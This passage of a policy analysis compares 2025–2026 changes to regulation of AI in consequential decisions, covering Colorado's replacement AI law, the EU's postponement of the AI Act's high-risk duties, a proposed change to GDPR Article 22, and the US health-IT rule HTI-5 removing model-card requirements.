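Under the proposal for waivers, the bank in the example would have to offer outside tests, a circuit breaker and a spare model before it could use its black box. The American guidance sets no enforceable standard, so the bank would need no waiver and would not have to offer anything. Supporters of the guidance could answer that a bank has its own reason to check its models, since it loses money when borrowers default. That argument is good for loans the model wrongly approves but weak for people it wrongly refuses, because the bank never finds out about those mistakes.

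### Colorado keeps the letter and drops the assessment

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions. It covered jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and several other areas. An organisation that used a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by it, and had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance, as well as any risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it.

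The two duties supported each other. If the state's attorney general accused an employer of carelessness, the employer could cite its assessments and other compliance work as evidence, even if nobody had read the assessments before the dispute. The law would then presume that the employer had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

People turned down with the help of such a system had separate rights. They were to be told the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what kinds of data it had used. They could also correct wrong data and appeal, and a person was to review the appeal where technically possible.

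Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill but wrote that he was worried about its effect on the technology industry and objected to regulating the results of using AI regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised the law on the grounds that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. The order also required the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

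Colorado's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, drops the impact assessments and the duty of care but keeps the duty to explain adverse outcomes, which applies from 1 January 2027.

This may look good for an individual applicant, since she still gets the document addressed to her and would probably never have seen an impact assessment. Employers and lenders also avoid repeatedly assessing systems that may never harm anyone, and they avoid a "reasonable care" standard that courts would have taken years to define.

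The objection is that a letter explaining one decision can't replace an assessment of how the system treats different groups. A rule can look harmless until someone makes that comparison, as with the Dutch student grants agency's points system. A Colorado applicant who is accurately told that a gap in her work history counted against her can't tell whether the system penalises gaps in a way that mostly affects women. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but Colorado's law no longer requires the employer to check for it in advance.

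### Europe postpones the paperwork

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of the EU's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU did not permanently remove any of these duties. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Without finished standards, a company could hardly be sure it had tested and documented its system properly.

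The postponed duties include most of the documentation requirements. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must describe the system's design and testing in a technical file, ensure that it keeps logs automatically, and give customers instructions that let them interpret its output. Some organisations must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

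The right to an explanation in Article 86 has probably applied since August, although existing systems seem to be exempt. Where the right does apply, the delay to suppliers' duties undermines it. A bank that rents its credit-scoring system has to explain the system's role in a refusal, but the supplier does not yet have to provide the instructions that would help the bank understand the score. The bank can demand those instructions in its contract, but if it doesn't, it can still write an explanation based on what the supplier's sales staff have told it.

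That exemption also weakens the postponed duties even after they take effect, because it gives companies a reason to launch systems before then and put off redesigning them. The missing standards are a strong reason to postpone the duties, but they don't explain why systems launched during the delay should stay exempt after the standards arrive.

### The separate proposal on Article 22

A second Commission proposal, published on the same day in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22 on fully automated decisions. It is still only a proposal, and the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties did not change Article 22.

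A company can currently use a contract to justify a fully automated decision only if automation is "necessary" for that contract. European data protection authorities have read this narrowly, so a bank with plenty of loan officers might struggle to show that it needs a machine to decide alone. The proposal would let the bank treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it. The Commission calls this a clarification that would give companies more legal certainty. The article would also change from a right not to be subject to such decisions to a list of conditions under which companies may make them.

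The existing safeguards and the right to an explanation under Article 15 would remain. A refused applicant might even be entitled to a fuller explanation than before, because if the bank removes its loan officer from the process, the decision becomes fully automated, and the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" clearly covers it.

With a fully automated process, the applicant would also lose the chance for a loan officer, who considers every application, to catch a wrong figure before she is refused. She would have to notice the problem herself and ask, and the record of American health insurers suggests that most people don't.

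Another part of the proposal could make explanations harder to get by letting companies refuse or charge for Article 15 requests from people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. CK's request would probably still be allowed, since she wanted to know whether the agency had scored her correctly. But a lender might argue that an applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim has a different purpose. The applicant would then have to go to court, which might well reject that argument because the Court of Justice has held that the explanation exists partly to help people contest decisions.

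### Model cards in American hospitals

The clearest example of removing documentation requirements comes from American health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

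ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* introduced what the agency called the first transparency requirements of their kind for predictive algorithms in certified software. From January 2025, software that offered a tool such as a sepsis alert had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, called "source attributes", which formed a kind of model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who developed and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its training data, its known risks, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

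ONC removed both requirements in its HTI-5 rule, finalised on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's procedural review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) adds in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to keep the facts up to date or show certifiers that they are monitoring for declining performance.

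In its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it expects lighter requirements to increase competition by bringing new companies into the market, and to leave developers more time for what hospitals need. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons specific to model cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the rule, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

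Doctors may well have ignored the cards, since a description of the training data doesn't help them treat someone with suspected sepsis. But a hospital's buyers and safety committee can use that description before the alert is switched on. If the card shows that a developer tested its alert only on adults, a children's hospital can reject the alert without any doctor there opening the card. How often clinicians look at the cards is therefore a poor measure of whether the cards protected patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some made this point about who the real readers were.

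Developers had also had to provide the cards for less than a year when the department proposed removing them in December 2025, which left little time to find out whether they were useful. A fairer test would have been to ask hospitals whether a card had ever led them to reject a tool, restrict its use or question its developer.

The financial case is just as hard to assess. The headline saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it cannot all be credited to the end of model cards. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven more. Much of that has nothing to do with AI. Pennic explains that the figure is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year for ever, with future savings discounted by 7% a year, so no one will save the full amount soon.

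The agency gave way on a good part of its original plan to remove 34 criteria, but it kept the change to model cards. The EHR Association (2026), the software developers' trade body, said it was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations and left out some changes the association had worried about. Its statement did not mention model cards.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for. The federal requirement had given both the same information without negotiation.

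Nonalgorithmic also warns that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, leaving the discrimination rule as the only federal minimum. This is slightly too pessimistic, because developers who want the FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check still have a reason to write much of what was on the card. But the FDA's condition is meant to inform doctors, so it may be less useful to the hospital's committee.

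In WISeR, a Medicare pilot scheme in six states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. The companies are paid partly from the savings on refused requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved 58% of the requests the AI had not. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

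Nonalgorithmic treats the companies' financial interest as the kind of fact model cards were meant to disclose. A card might have named who funded the software, but it would hardly have shown in advance that clinicians would approve most of what the AI had held back. That became known only because someone recorded the decisions. The example supports keeping records of results and letting outsiders see them more than it supports model cards.

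### What each measure cut

| Measure | Explanations to individuals | Documentation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Unchanged | Still advised for most models, but not for generative or agentic AI | Cut: no supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Kept | Cut: no impact assessments | Cut: no duty of care to enforce |
| EU Regulation 2026/1744 | Kept on paper, but hard to use | Postponed to December 2027 | Postponed with the duties |
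| Proposed change to GDPR Article 22 | Kept, but companies could refuse more requests | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| US health software rule HTI-5 | None required before or after | Cut: no model cards | Cut: certifiers no longer check them |

None of the five laws and proposals abolishes an individual's existing right to an explanation. Four remove, postpone or weaken the records that experts and supervisors use, or the power to demand those records. California is a partial exception because it reduced the number of decisions people can ask about and dropped the notice that would have prompted them to ask.

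Legislators have practical reasons for this choice. An organisation has to document a system before using it to make decisions, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas it has to write explanations only for people it turns down or people who ask. A right to know why is also easier to defend in public than a documentation requirement. But the person writing the explanation often depends on that documentation. An employer that has never assessed its hiring software can still send every rejected applicant a letter explaining the decision, though it will know less about whether the explanation is true.
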